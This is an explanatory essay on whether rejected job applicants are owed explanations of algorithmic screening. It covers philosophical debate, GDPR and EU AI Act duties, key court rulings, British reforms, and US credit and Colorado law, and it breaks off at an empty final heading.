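The most developed case for a right to explanation is in the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The right to explanation* (2022). It discusses IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate its schoolteachers. The city fired teachers partly because of their scores, and those teachers could find nobody to explain why. Their colleague Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

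Vredenburgh argues that such people lose the capacity for *informed self-advocacy*, which covers representing their interests to those who make the rules, planning their conduct around the rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. This capacity matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. Few people can opt out of looking for work, and if employers won't disclose what they reward, jobseekers can't sensibly decide which qualifications to spend years acquiring.

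This argument has two kinds of critic. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, though they accept that explanations are sometimes valuable. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, accept that organisations sometimes owe people detailed explanations but think that self-advocacy is the wrong foundation for a general right. They argue that a useful explanation must be true and open to independent checking, but that in some decisions people discover the right criteria only as they go along, and would decide worse if they had to stick to reasons outsiders could verify. They would instead base the duty to explain on legality, fairness and trust.

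How strongly this objection applies to hiring depends on the stage. A panel choosing a new head of research may not know what it is looking for until it meets the right person. The employer's formula is the opposite case, because somebody fixed every criterion before the first application arrived, and explaining them doesn't make the scores less accurate. Much early screening is closer to the formula. If the employer tells a language model only to find "the strongest candidates", the model is closer to the panel, but the employer could reduce the problem by giving it definite criteria.

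People can know a model's criteria and still not know whether they are any good. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that people often confuse when they call for explanation. A model is *inscrutable* if people can't get a sensible description of its rules, and *nonintuitive* if they can't see why those rules make sense. A rule that gives extra points to people who apply on a Tuesday would be easy to describe but nonintuitive, because people couldn't see what the day has to do with the job.

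People normally use intuition to judge a rule once it has been described to them, and Selbst and Barocas warn against relying on this. Developers often value machine learning because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, so a strange rule may be sound. Intuition can also let an unsound rule pass. A manager might never ask for evidence that career gaps make skills rusty, because the claim sounds plausible. Selbst and Barocas therefore recommend examining how the model was developed as well as the model itself. For the career gap, that means asking who included it, what data they used, what they were trying to predict and whether they tried leaving it out. A developer who kept records can answer these questions even when the model is a black box.

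### What disclosure costs

Employers have reasons to withhold some information. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines four objections to full transparency: publishing the data could invade people's privacy, publishing the algorithm could let people game it, companies could lose their competitive edge, and complex systems would remain opaque anyway. Most of these are stronger objections to publishing everything than to telling one applicant why she was rejected.

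Gaming is a risk when a score rewards something applicants can fake. Suppose the advert lists ten required skills and the software counts how many appear in each CV. The applicant could add the four she lacks, gain eight points and pass with 71 without having learned anything. Studying to raise her test mark would be gaming only if the test measured nothing useful. So the employer has more reason to keep quiet about how it counts keywords than about how much weight it gives the test. It could also verify the skills at interview. Secrecy does not stop all gaming, because applicants with contacts inside the company or money for a coach may still find out the criteria.

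Trade secrets are a narrower problem. The OECD does not generally expect companies to publish their source code or datasets. It suggests giving the main factors in a decision, or explaining why cases that look similar had different results. An employer can do either without handing over the software. However, applicants could combine what they are each told to work out the formula. It contains five numbers unknown to outsiders, the starting points and the four weights, and five applicants with sufficiently different backgrounds could calculate them all by pooling their figures and exact scores. That would matter little, since the employer should be willing to defend the formula, and the same method could not reconstruct a language model.

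Explaining also takes time and money, and the OECD warns that the burden may fall disproportionately on smaller firms. Adding detail can make an explanation less informative, because an applicant may miss the five-point penalty in a ten-page account of the system. The employer could send a short explanation first and offer the rest on request. Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts, who could deal with material that most applicants lack the time or training to use.

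### When a partial explanation is enough

These arguments support a test for how much to explain. The employer should identify who needs the explanation and what that person is trying to do. The explanation is enough if it is true, arrives in time to be useful, and leaves out nothing that would change what that person does next. Plausible reasons are not enough, so the employer needs evidence that the reasons it gives affected the result.

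Suppose the employer sends the applicant the four figures it used and asks her to report any mistakes within two weeks, while the job is still open. She sees that the software recorded a gap of ten months when it was really four. She doesn't need the formula to report this, so the explanation is enough for correcting errors. The employer can then rescore her application, and her new score is 66.

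Now suppose the figures were right and she wants to know how to do better. The employer tells her that her test mark was low but doesn't mention the gap. She studies, applies again a month later and raises her mark from 60 to 75. That adds six points, so she scores 69 and fails by one because of the five-point penalty for the gap. Everything the employer told her was true, but if she had known about the penalty, she might have challenged it or looked for work elsewhere.

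An explanation can also fail when it explains the score completely. Suppose she took the ten months off to have a baby and suspects that the formula disadvantages women. The employer sends her the full table of weights and points. She can now see how the formula produced her 63, but not whether the penalty is related to the job or how often it keeps women below the pass mark. To answer her, the employer would have to produce its evidence for the penalty and the results for its other applicants.

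## What European and British law requires employers to explain

An employer in the EU may owe a rejected applicant an explanation under two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the use of personal data with or without AI. The AI Act's main duties for hiring tools don't begin until December 2027. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed the rules on automated decisions.

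### From the application form to the access request

Most GDPR duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data. In hiring this is usually the employer, even if a vendor runs the software.

The first duty arises when someone applies. Under Article 13, an employer that plans to let software make significant decisions without human involvement must tell applicants so when it collects their data. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Article 14 requires the same when the data come from elsewhere, such as a networking site. The employer can give every applicant the same notice, because nobody has been scored yet.

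Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so automatic rejection is covered. An employer may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented.

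Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because people who need a job can't freely refuse. The contract exception is more likely to work for an employer that attracts very large numbers of applicants. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that a company with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. A company with 40 applications would struggle to argue the same. An employer that relies on either exception must let applicants get a person to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health, which could matter if a CV gives illness as the reason for a career gap.

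Under Article 15, an applicant who asks can get a copy of her data and meaningful information about the logic of any solely automated decision. The employer normally has a month to reply, or up to three for complex requests.

### When a score counts as a decision

Employers often argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a recruiter made the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, weakened this defence in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions.

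The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that borrowers couldn't get the score explained if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency would have had no duty to explain it.

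Hiring has the same division of knowledge between vendor and employer. If an employer rejects nearly everyone a vendor's tool scores low, the scoring probably counts as the decision, even if a recruiter enters the rejection. The vendor might then owe an explanation itself if it acts as a controller, but the duty stays with the employer if the vendor only processes data on the employer's instructions.

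The Court didn't specify how strong the reliance has to be. Under the 2018 guidelines, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The manager in the UK regulator's traffic-light example, who glanced at the red candidates before rejecting them, would probably not meet that standard. An employer that claims real human involvement would benefit from recording how often its recruiters depart from the score.

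### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The firm went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had disclosed a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the firm had arrived at her score. The firm then provided nothing more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had complied.

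CK went back to court, where the judge appointed an expert to work out what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would receive the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet she had been turned down for a €10 contract.

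The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people could not use either to understand the decision. The controller must provide an explanation even if its system is complex.

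The reasoning is that people can't contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it, so the right to contest would mean little without a right to those reasons. This is close to the test in the previous section, which an explanation passes if it leaves out nothing that would change what its recipient does next.

The Court also suggested one way to comply. In a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For the applicant who scored 63 under the points formula, it might read:

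> You scored 63 and needed 70. Without the ten-month gap in your career, you would have scored 68. With no gap and a test mark of 65 instead of 60, you would have scored 70 and passed this stage.

She learns more from this explanation than from the formula alone, and it takes less time to read. The employer could reasonably attach the formula too, since the Court objected to sending a complex formula without an explanation, and this one fits on a single line.

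The Court pointed out that people can check their data under the general right of access in Article 15, which also covers profiles that the controller has generated. The applicant should therefore be able to see her score of 63 and the ten-month gap that the software recorded, without needing the right to an explanation.

### Who decides what is secret

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court rather than simply refuse to explain. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides whether the person may see all of the information or only part. The Court of Justice of the European Union also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because these interests must be weighed case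 by case and national law can't settle the outcome in advance.

The harder problem for employers may be that the secret belongs to the vendor, and an employer can't give a court information the vendor has never shared. Employers can best deal with this before buying the tool, by putting a right to the information in the contract.

### Whether a hollow explanation would comply

The judgment makes it harder than critics suggest for a company to satisfy these rights with an explanation that reveals very little, but it leaves some gaps.

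If the employer told the applicant that it "compared her skills and experience with the requirements of the role", it wouldn't be explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to her, because that describes almost any hiring process. It could truthfully say that she would have passed with three more years of experience, since she would have scored 72, but this would leave out the penalty for her career gap. That explanation would probably fail too, because the Court requires explanations to let people understand *which* of their personal data were used in the decision.

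A more careful employer could list the gap among five factors and then give only the counterfactual about experience. The judgment doesn't clearly forbid this, because the Court did not require controllers to rank the factors or reveal their weights, and it left national courts to judge what is enough in a particular case. An applicant could argue that she still didn't understand why she was rejected, but she would first have to suspect that the gap mattered more than the employer had suggested.

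False explanations are harder to catch. The Austrian court had asked whether people must receive enough information to verify what the controller tells them. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list or require the firm to give CK other people's scores to compare with her own. CK could tell something was wrong because she had been refused despite a glowing assessment. An applicant whose employer gives plausible but wrong reasons would have no such clue, and would have to persuade an authority or a court to investigate.

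Article 15 also doesn't require employers to justify the factors they use. An employer has to tell an applicant that it used her career gap to score her, but it doesn't have to show that people with gaps do the job less well. To get that evidence, she will usually need to rely on discrimination law.

The word "actually" is the hardest to satisfy when the employer uses a language model. The employer can accurately describe the procedure, including which documents the model received, its instructions and the pass mark. Nobody can fully describe the principles by which the model scored the documents. But the employer can rerun the model with the gap removed and report the result, which is the kind of information the Court suggested. An employer that has run no such tests and passes on the model's written reasons for its score can't be confident that it has described the principles actually applied.

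### Matching explanation methods to legal duties

Lawyers and engineers often mean different things by "explanation". In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to connect the two meanings. They worked out which properties the AI Act's explanation duties require of a method, such as faithfulness to the model or stability when the input barely changes, and rated ten popular post-hoc methods from 1 to 5 on seven such properties.

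SHAP, the feature attribution method described earlier, scored 5 for leaving out inputs that made no difference and 5 for including those that did. DiCE, which searches for small changes that would reverse a decision, also scored 5 for leaving out irrelevant inputs but only 1 for stability. Its search starts from a random point, so two nearly identical applicants could get quite different advice about how to pass.

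These ratings are informed opinions that ChatGPT drafted and the researchers revised, one by one, after reviewing the literature. The researchers warn that a high rating doesn't prove legal compliance. SHAP's top ratings should also be read with caution, given the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues. An employer that wants to tell an applicant how a different test mark would have affected her result, as the Court suggested, should rerun the model with that mark instead of relying on SHAP.

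### What the AI Act adds

Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The entry covers systems for targeting job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Tools that do only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt, unless they profile people, which includes scoring applicants.

The points formula may fall outside the Act. The Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires that the system "infers" how to generate its outputs. The formula probably meets this definition if a machine-learning procedure set its weights using data on past recruits, but probably doesn't if the employer's staff chose them by hand, because it then infers nothing. The GDPR covers the formula in either case.

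For systems that do count, the duties start with the developer. Article 13 requires the developer's instructions to cover accuracy figures and any features that help explain the system's output. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to interpret its output correctly, disregard it or stop the system.

The employer's own duties are mostly in Article 26. The employer must follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Those logs may be the only record of what happened to a particular application. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, and tell workers' representatives before it uses one on staff.

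Employers that build their own tools may take on the developer's duties too. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of a recruiting team using Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores and shortlists candidates. The employer could become the provider of a high-risk system, with no vendor to supply the instructions.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives applicants a right to an explanation when an employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

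Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require software to have made the decision alone. If a recruiter reads the application, considers the score and then rejects the applicant, Article 86 can still apply, and the main elements of the decision would include the recruiter's own reasons. However, it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It therefore adds most when a person was involved, since the GDPR already covers fully automated rejections. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR overshadows it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues that Article 86 explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If courts agree, they are likely to draw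 on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment.

### Which AI Act duties apply now

For hiring tools, the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Much of the published advice still gives the original date.

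Even after that date, the high-risk duties will not apply to many tools. If a vendor launches a product before then, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model of the system, so a new customer could start using an unchanged product in 2029 without triggering the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they change.

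The start date of Article 86 is less clear, but on a plain reading applicants can already use it. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, provisions without a date of their own have applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has none. The European Parliament and Council postponed three sections of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows. An Austrian government handbook, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), also gives 2 August 2026, though it predates the amendment.

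Two other provisions point to a later start. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies hiring tools as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Article 111, which contains the exemption for existing products, limits when "this Regulation" as a whole applies to operators of older high-risk systems, including employers that use them. Every tool in use today went into service before December 2027. If Article 111 is taken literally, applicants could claim nothing under Article 86 until then, and possibly for years afterwards.

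The argument from Article 111 seems the stronger of the two, but neither the final text nor law firms' summaries settle the question. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* lists December 2027 as the date for the transparency and oversight duties for recruitment tools, while SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) advises checking each provision's date rather than assuming that all of them have moved. An employer loses little by answering Article 86 requests now, because it should already know what part its software played in a rejection.

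### Stronger rules for workers and borrowers

The AI Act lets member states give workers more protection, as Spain had already done. Since 2021, Spanish employers have had to tell works councils about the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The law doesn't entitle rejected applicants to this information, but a works council can ask about a penalty for career gaps before it lowers anyone's score, and has more bargaining power than a single jobseeker.

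Borrowers have a clearer right to an explanation than jobseekers do. Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, and for a person to review the result. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. These duties still apply if an employee approves the software's recommendation, whereas an employer that adds real human review takes its decisions outside Article 22.

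### How British law differs

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. Employers no longer need one of the three exceptions to let software reject applicants. They can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health.

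In return, employers must give people information about significant automated decisions taken about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Applicants can still ask for meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account but don't have to follow it, so the EU's detailed standard for explanations doesn't automatically apply in Britain.

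The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". When employers judge whether human involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The 16 employers that the ICO thought were probably letting software decide may therefore owe safeguards they have never offered.

The AI Act can also apply to British employers, because it covers deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. A company in Manchester that screens candidates for a job in Dublin could therefore have to comply.

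### The applicant under each regime

The table shows how these rules apply to the rejected applicant, assuming that a language model scored her application and that the AI Act's hiring duties are in force and cover the tool. A system that uses a language model clearly counts as AI.

| | Software decides alone | Recruiter makes a real decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Employer needs an exception; she can get an explanation, a human review and a chance to contest | She can see and correct her data, including the score; no clear right to the logic |
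| EU: AI Act | Notice that AI is used; Article 86 mostly gives way to the GDPR | Notice that AI is used; explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Britain | No special exception needed unless sensitive data are used; information, human review and a chance to contest | She can see and correct her data, including the score; no equivalent of Article 86 |

If the employer used the hand-written formula instead, the AI Act row would probably no longer apply. Under the GDPR she would still get an explanation of a fully automatic rejection, and the employer could easily write it. But if a recruiter had really considered her application alongside her score of 63, she might have no right to learn that the gap lowered her score by five points, even though the employer could tell her in one sentence.

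Real human involvement requires more than seeing the score. Suppose the recruiter opens her application, notices that the ten months were parental leave, and has the power to put her through despite her score of 63. If the recruiter still rejects her because she lacks two skills the job needs, a person has made the decision. An explanation under Article 86 should then give the missing skills as a main reason and describe how far the score influenced the recruiter. If the recruiter only confirms a list of everyone who scored below 70, European and British law are both likely to treat the rejection as automated, and she can ask for a human review.

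## What American law requires employers to explain

No US federal law entitles every rejected job applicant to an explanation. But lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, and a few states now place comparable duties on employers that use software to screen applicants. Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the most detailed.

### How lenders explain a refusal

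Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must send an *adverse action notice*, usually within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must either give specific reasons or say that the person can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the *principal reasons*, meaning the few factors that mattered most. A lender can't simply write that the person fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that lenders must disclose a principal reason even if the person won't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

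If the points formula scored loan applications instead of job applications, telling an applicant "You scored 63 and needed 70" would not be enough. The lender would have to name the career gap if it was a principal reason. But the commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the notice could leave out the five points.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to complex algorithms. It told lenders not to use a model if they couldn't then give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. A second circular, in 2023, warned them against picking the closest reason from a standard checklist. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

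The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should confirm that a circular is still in force before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not from the circulars. Neither the Act nor the regulation contains an exception for models that are hard to explain.

### Background checks and the Eightfold lawsuit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't cover job applications, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers some of the information that employers buy. It regulates *consumer reports*, which outside companies compile about people for decisions on credit, insurance or employment. A criminal record check is one example.

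An employer must tell the applicant that it wants such a report and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must send her a copy and a summary of her rights, so that she can point out mistakes while the decision can still change. After rejecting her, it must tell her which company supplied the report and how to dispute it. The employer never has to give its reasons. Seeing the report helps her correct errors, but she may still not know which part of it affected the decision.

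The issue in *Kistler v. Eightfold* is whether an applicant's score can be a consumer report. Eightfold AI sells software that large employers use to assess candidates. Two jobseekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in a California court in January 2026. They allege that it collects information about candidates from outside their applications and scores their likely success from 0 to 5. They say it does this without giving candidates the disclosures and the chance to dispute errors that the law requires. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

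The answer depends largely on where the information comes from and what the vendor does with it. A vendor that collects details about an applicant from many sources and sells employers a score resembles a background-check company, while one whose software only applies the employer's own formula to the applicant's CV looks more like a supplier of office software. The consumer bureau supported a broad reading in a 2024 circular on scores used in hiring, but withdrew the circular in 2025. Courts can still adopt that reading because the statute hasn't changed. Employers should check the status of the case before assuming either answer.

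If the jobseekers' argument succeeds, an employer that buys scores from such a vendor would have to show the applicant her score of 63 before making the rejection final. She could then dispute a wrongly recorded gap, but she still wouldn't have a federal right to learn that the gap lowered her score by five points.

### Colorado's replacement for its 2024 law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive state law to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk AI, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which drops that duty and concentrates on what employers and other deployers must tell people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records a 57 to 6 vote in the House, followed by final passage in the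 Senate by 34 to 1.

The Act covers technology that uses personal data to compute an output, such as a score or ranking, that helps someone make a decision about a person. Unlike the EU's definition of AI, this definition doesn't require the system to infer anything, so it can cover the employer's hand-written formula. The Act exempts spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning. A recruiter who worked out the 63 in a spreadsheet and then thought about the result might be exempt, but an employer whose software automatically rejects everyone below 70 probably wouldn't be.

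Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that small employers and non-profits also have to comply. The Act protects applicants who live in Colorado and anyone a company doing business there considers for an opportunity in the state.

### When a score influences a decision

An employer has duties under the Act only if the software "materially influences" the decision. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or by narrowing the choice. Clerical uses don't count. Software that only summarises applications for a person to read doesn't count either, unless it also produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result.

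Whether a score affected a recruiter's judgement is hard to prove, even for the recruiter. The state's attorney general dealt with this by adopting a presumption, in rules dated 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text. If a tool scores, ranks, classifies or recommends a person, and the employer reviews the output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output materially influenced it. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding:

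- independently analysed substantial information other than the output
- had enough time to do so
- had the authority and expertise to reach their own view.

Evidence that the employer decided against the tool's recommendation also helps.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer can't rebut it.

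Whether the applicant who scored 63 gets an explanation could therefore depend on the recruiter's notes. If the recruiter read her application, concluded that she lacked two skills the job needs, and wrote this down at the time, the employer could argue that the score made no difference. That argument would probably fail if the recruiter spent ten seconds on her application with the 63 on the screen. If the software rejected her before anyone looked, the state wouldn't need the presumption, since the score plainly determined the outcome.

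Colorado's Act therefore covers many decisions that European data protection law treats as made by humans. It also gives employers a reason to keep better records of human review, because a good record can take a decision outside the Act's scope.

### What the employer has to disclose

Before using the software, the employer must clearly notify applicants that it will play a part in the decision and tell them how to get more information. A prominent notice near the application form is enough.

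If the software materially influences a rejection, the employer must send the applicant a further disclosure within 30 days of the decision. The disclosure must describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain the applicant's rights and provide a simple way to ask for details, including the tool's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data used. Under the adopted rules, the employer has 15 days to answer such a request, according to Staney.

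Principal reasons appear in the August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, but not in the Act itself. The draft borrows heavily from credit law and would require an employer to give the principal reasons for a rejection specifically, so citing "internal standards" wouldn't be enough. If a score was among the reasons, the employer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If the reason was an inference, such as a guess about someone's social class from their address and work history, the employer would have to identify the inference and the data. It would also have to disclose any fact that led to automatic rejection.

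Under these requirements, the applicant would learn far more than she would from most rejection emails, including that she scored 63 and that the score drew on her experience, test mark, skills and career gap. But the draft's examples set a fairly low standard for detail. In one, an employer tells a software developer that it refused her a promotion because of her "performance evaluation scores for the past 6 years" and a technical assessment. The employer doesn't tell her how far short she fell or which of the two mattered more. An employer could follow that example and tell the rejected applicant that the reasons were "your test mark and employment history", leaving her to guess that "employment history" meant ten months out of work.

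The draft also has an odd gap: applicants rejected by a tool that uses consumer reports could get less of an explanation than those rejected by a tool that doesn't. In the draft's example, an employer uses such a tool to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview and sends the other 77 the notices that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. Those notices don't have to give reasons. If they also explain how to get details of the tool and exercise the applicants' rights, the employer doesn't have to send separate Colorado disclosures.

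### Employers that can't explain their tools

Under one clause in the August draft, an employer would not have complied if it couldn't explain how the tool influenced the decision or used the person's data, or if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons. This would have mattered especially for black-box models, because an employer couldn't have satisfied the clause by admitting that its language model was too complex to understand. It would have had to find the reasons by some reliable method or stop letting the model influence rejections.

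The Department of Law revised the draft in October and again before adopting it in November. The adopted rules might not repeat this clause or the draft's wording on principal reasons, so employers should check the adopted text on both points before choosing a tool.

The Act puts some pressure on employers even without the clause. They must truthfully describe the software's role, although "a language model scored your application and we rejected everyone below 70" might be enough. The definition of human review is more demanding, because the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the software's output. If nobody at the employer or the vendor knows what those factors were, the employer can't offer the review that the Act describes. This requirement is still weaker than the draft clause, because employers owe applicants a review only when it is commercially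 reasonable.

From January 2027, the developer of a hiring tool must give employers the information they reasonably need for their disclosures, along with the tool's known limitations and instructions for human review. Developers can withhold trade secrets from employers, and employers can withhold them from applicants, as long as they say that they are withholding information.

A developer owes this help only if it marketed, configured or otherwise supplied its product for such decisions. An employer that pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot would probably still owe applicants an explanation, but couldn't require the chatbot's developer to provide the documentation it needs to write one.

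### Corrections and human review

A rejected applicant can ask for the personal data used in the decision and correct factual errors in it. She can't demand a different score just because she disagrees with it, since the Act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction.

If the software had recorded her four-month gap as ten months, she could therefore have the gap corrected but couldn't directly ask for a score of 66. Under the August draft, she could ask for reconsideration, and the employer would have to repeat the decision using the right data and tell her the result, which in this case would still be a rejection. The draft gave employers 45 days to respond to requests for data or corrections. Under the draft, if the employer got the information from someone other than the applicant and had nothing to support it, her word that it was wrong would be enough.

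She can also ask for human review. The reviewer must be trained and have the power to change the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence rather than default to the software's output. Staney reports that, under the adopted rules, the employer must acknowledge the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist the reviewer.

Employers can refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when they can do so. The August draft listed factors such as the harm to the applicant, whether it can be reversed, the employer's size and the cost of the review, and required the employer to prove that the review wasn't commercially reasonable. An employer only has to review the applicants who ask, so having 10,000 applicants is a weak reason to refuse.

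What the applicant writes in her request could affect how much the reviewer examines. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software refuses someone a credit card because their credit score is below the minimum. The reviewer checks only that the software worked properly. A reviewer could treat the job applicant the same way, since 63 is below 70. But if she explains that her ten months away were parental leave and sends evidence, she is challenging what the formula counts. The draft suggests that the reviewer should then consider her evidence and decide whether it changes the result.

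### Objections from business and consumer groups

Business groups most sharply criticized the October draft's presumption that an output had influenced an employer's decision if the employer had seen it and it matched the decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree, so the rule would catch employers whose recruiters had reached the same conclusion independently. Crenshaw also feared that employers would see less point in paying for human review. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, had complained in July that the Act's threshold was much lower than California's.

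Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, but only the employer knows how its recruiter reached the decision, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence. A mistaken presumption also does limited harm. The employer has to send a disclosure and deal with requests, but as Staney notes, the presumption settles whether the Act applies, not whether the employer discriminated against anyone.

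The Chamber also objected to a requirement to name every source of personal data, including the sources that a vendor's own suppliers used. This objection is stronger, because an employer may have no way to trace data through several companies. But an applicant trying to correct an error needs to know where it came from, and she couldn't tell from "public records" whom to contact. If the employer named the company that supplied it with the data, she would at least know whom to contact first.

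Crenshaw also argued that disclosing scores could help people reverse-engineer a model, though this is mainly a risk for simple formulas. Without the score, applicants would find it hard to tell whether a correction had changed anything.

Business groups also wanted more time. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups raised concerns about the tight schedule at the end of October. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general kept the January date but promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

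By contrast, the privacy group EPIC joined two other consumer advocates, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, in calling for stronger rules. An EPIC lawyer also testified at the public hearing on 26 October. The Act doesn't let applicants sue over a missing or inadequate explanation, so they depend on the attorney general to enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must give employers 60 days to fix any fixable violation, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Applicants keep their existing rights to sue for discrimination.

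### The lawsuit that has delayed enforcement

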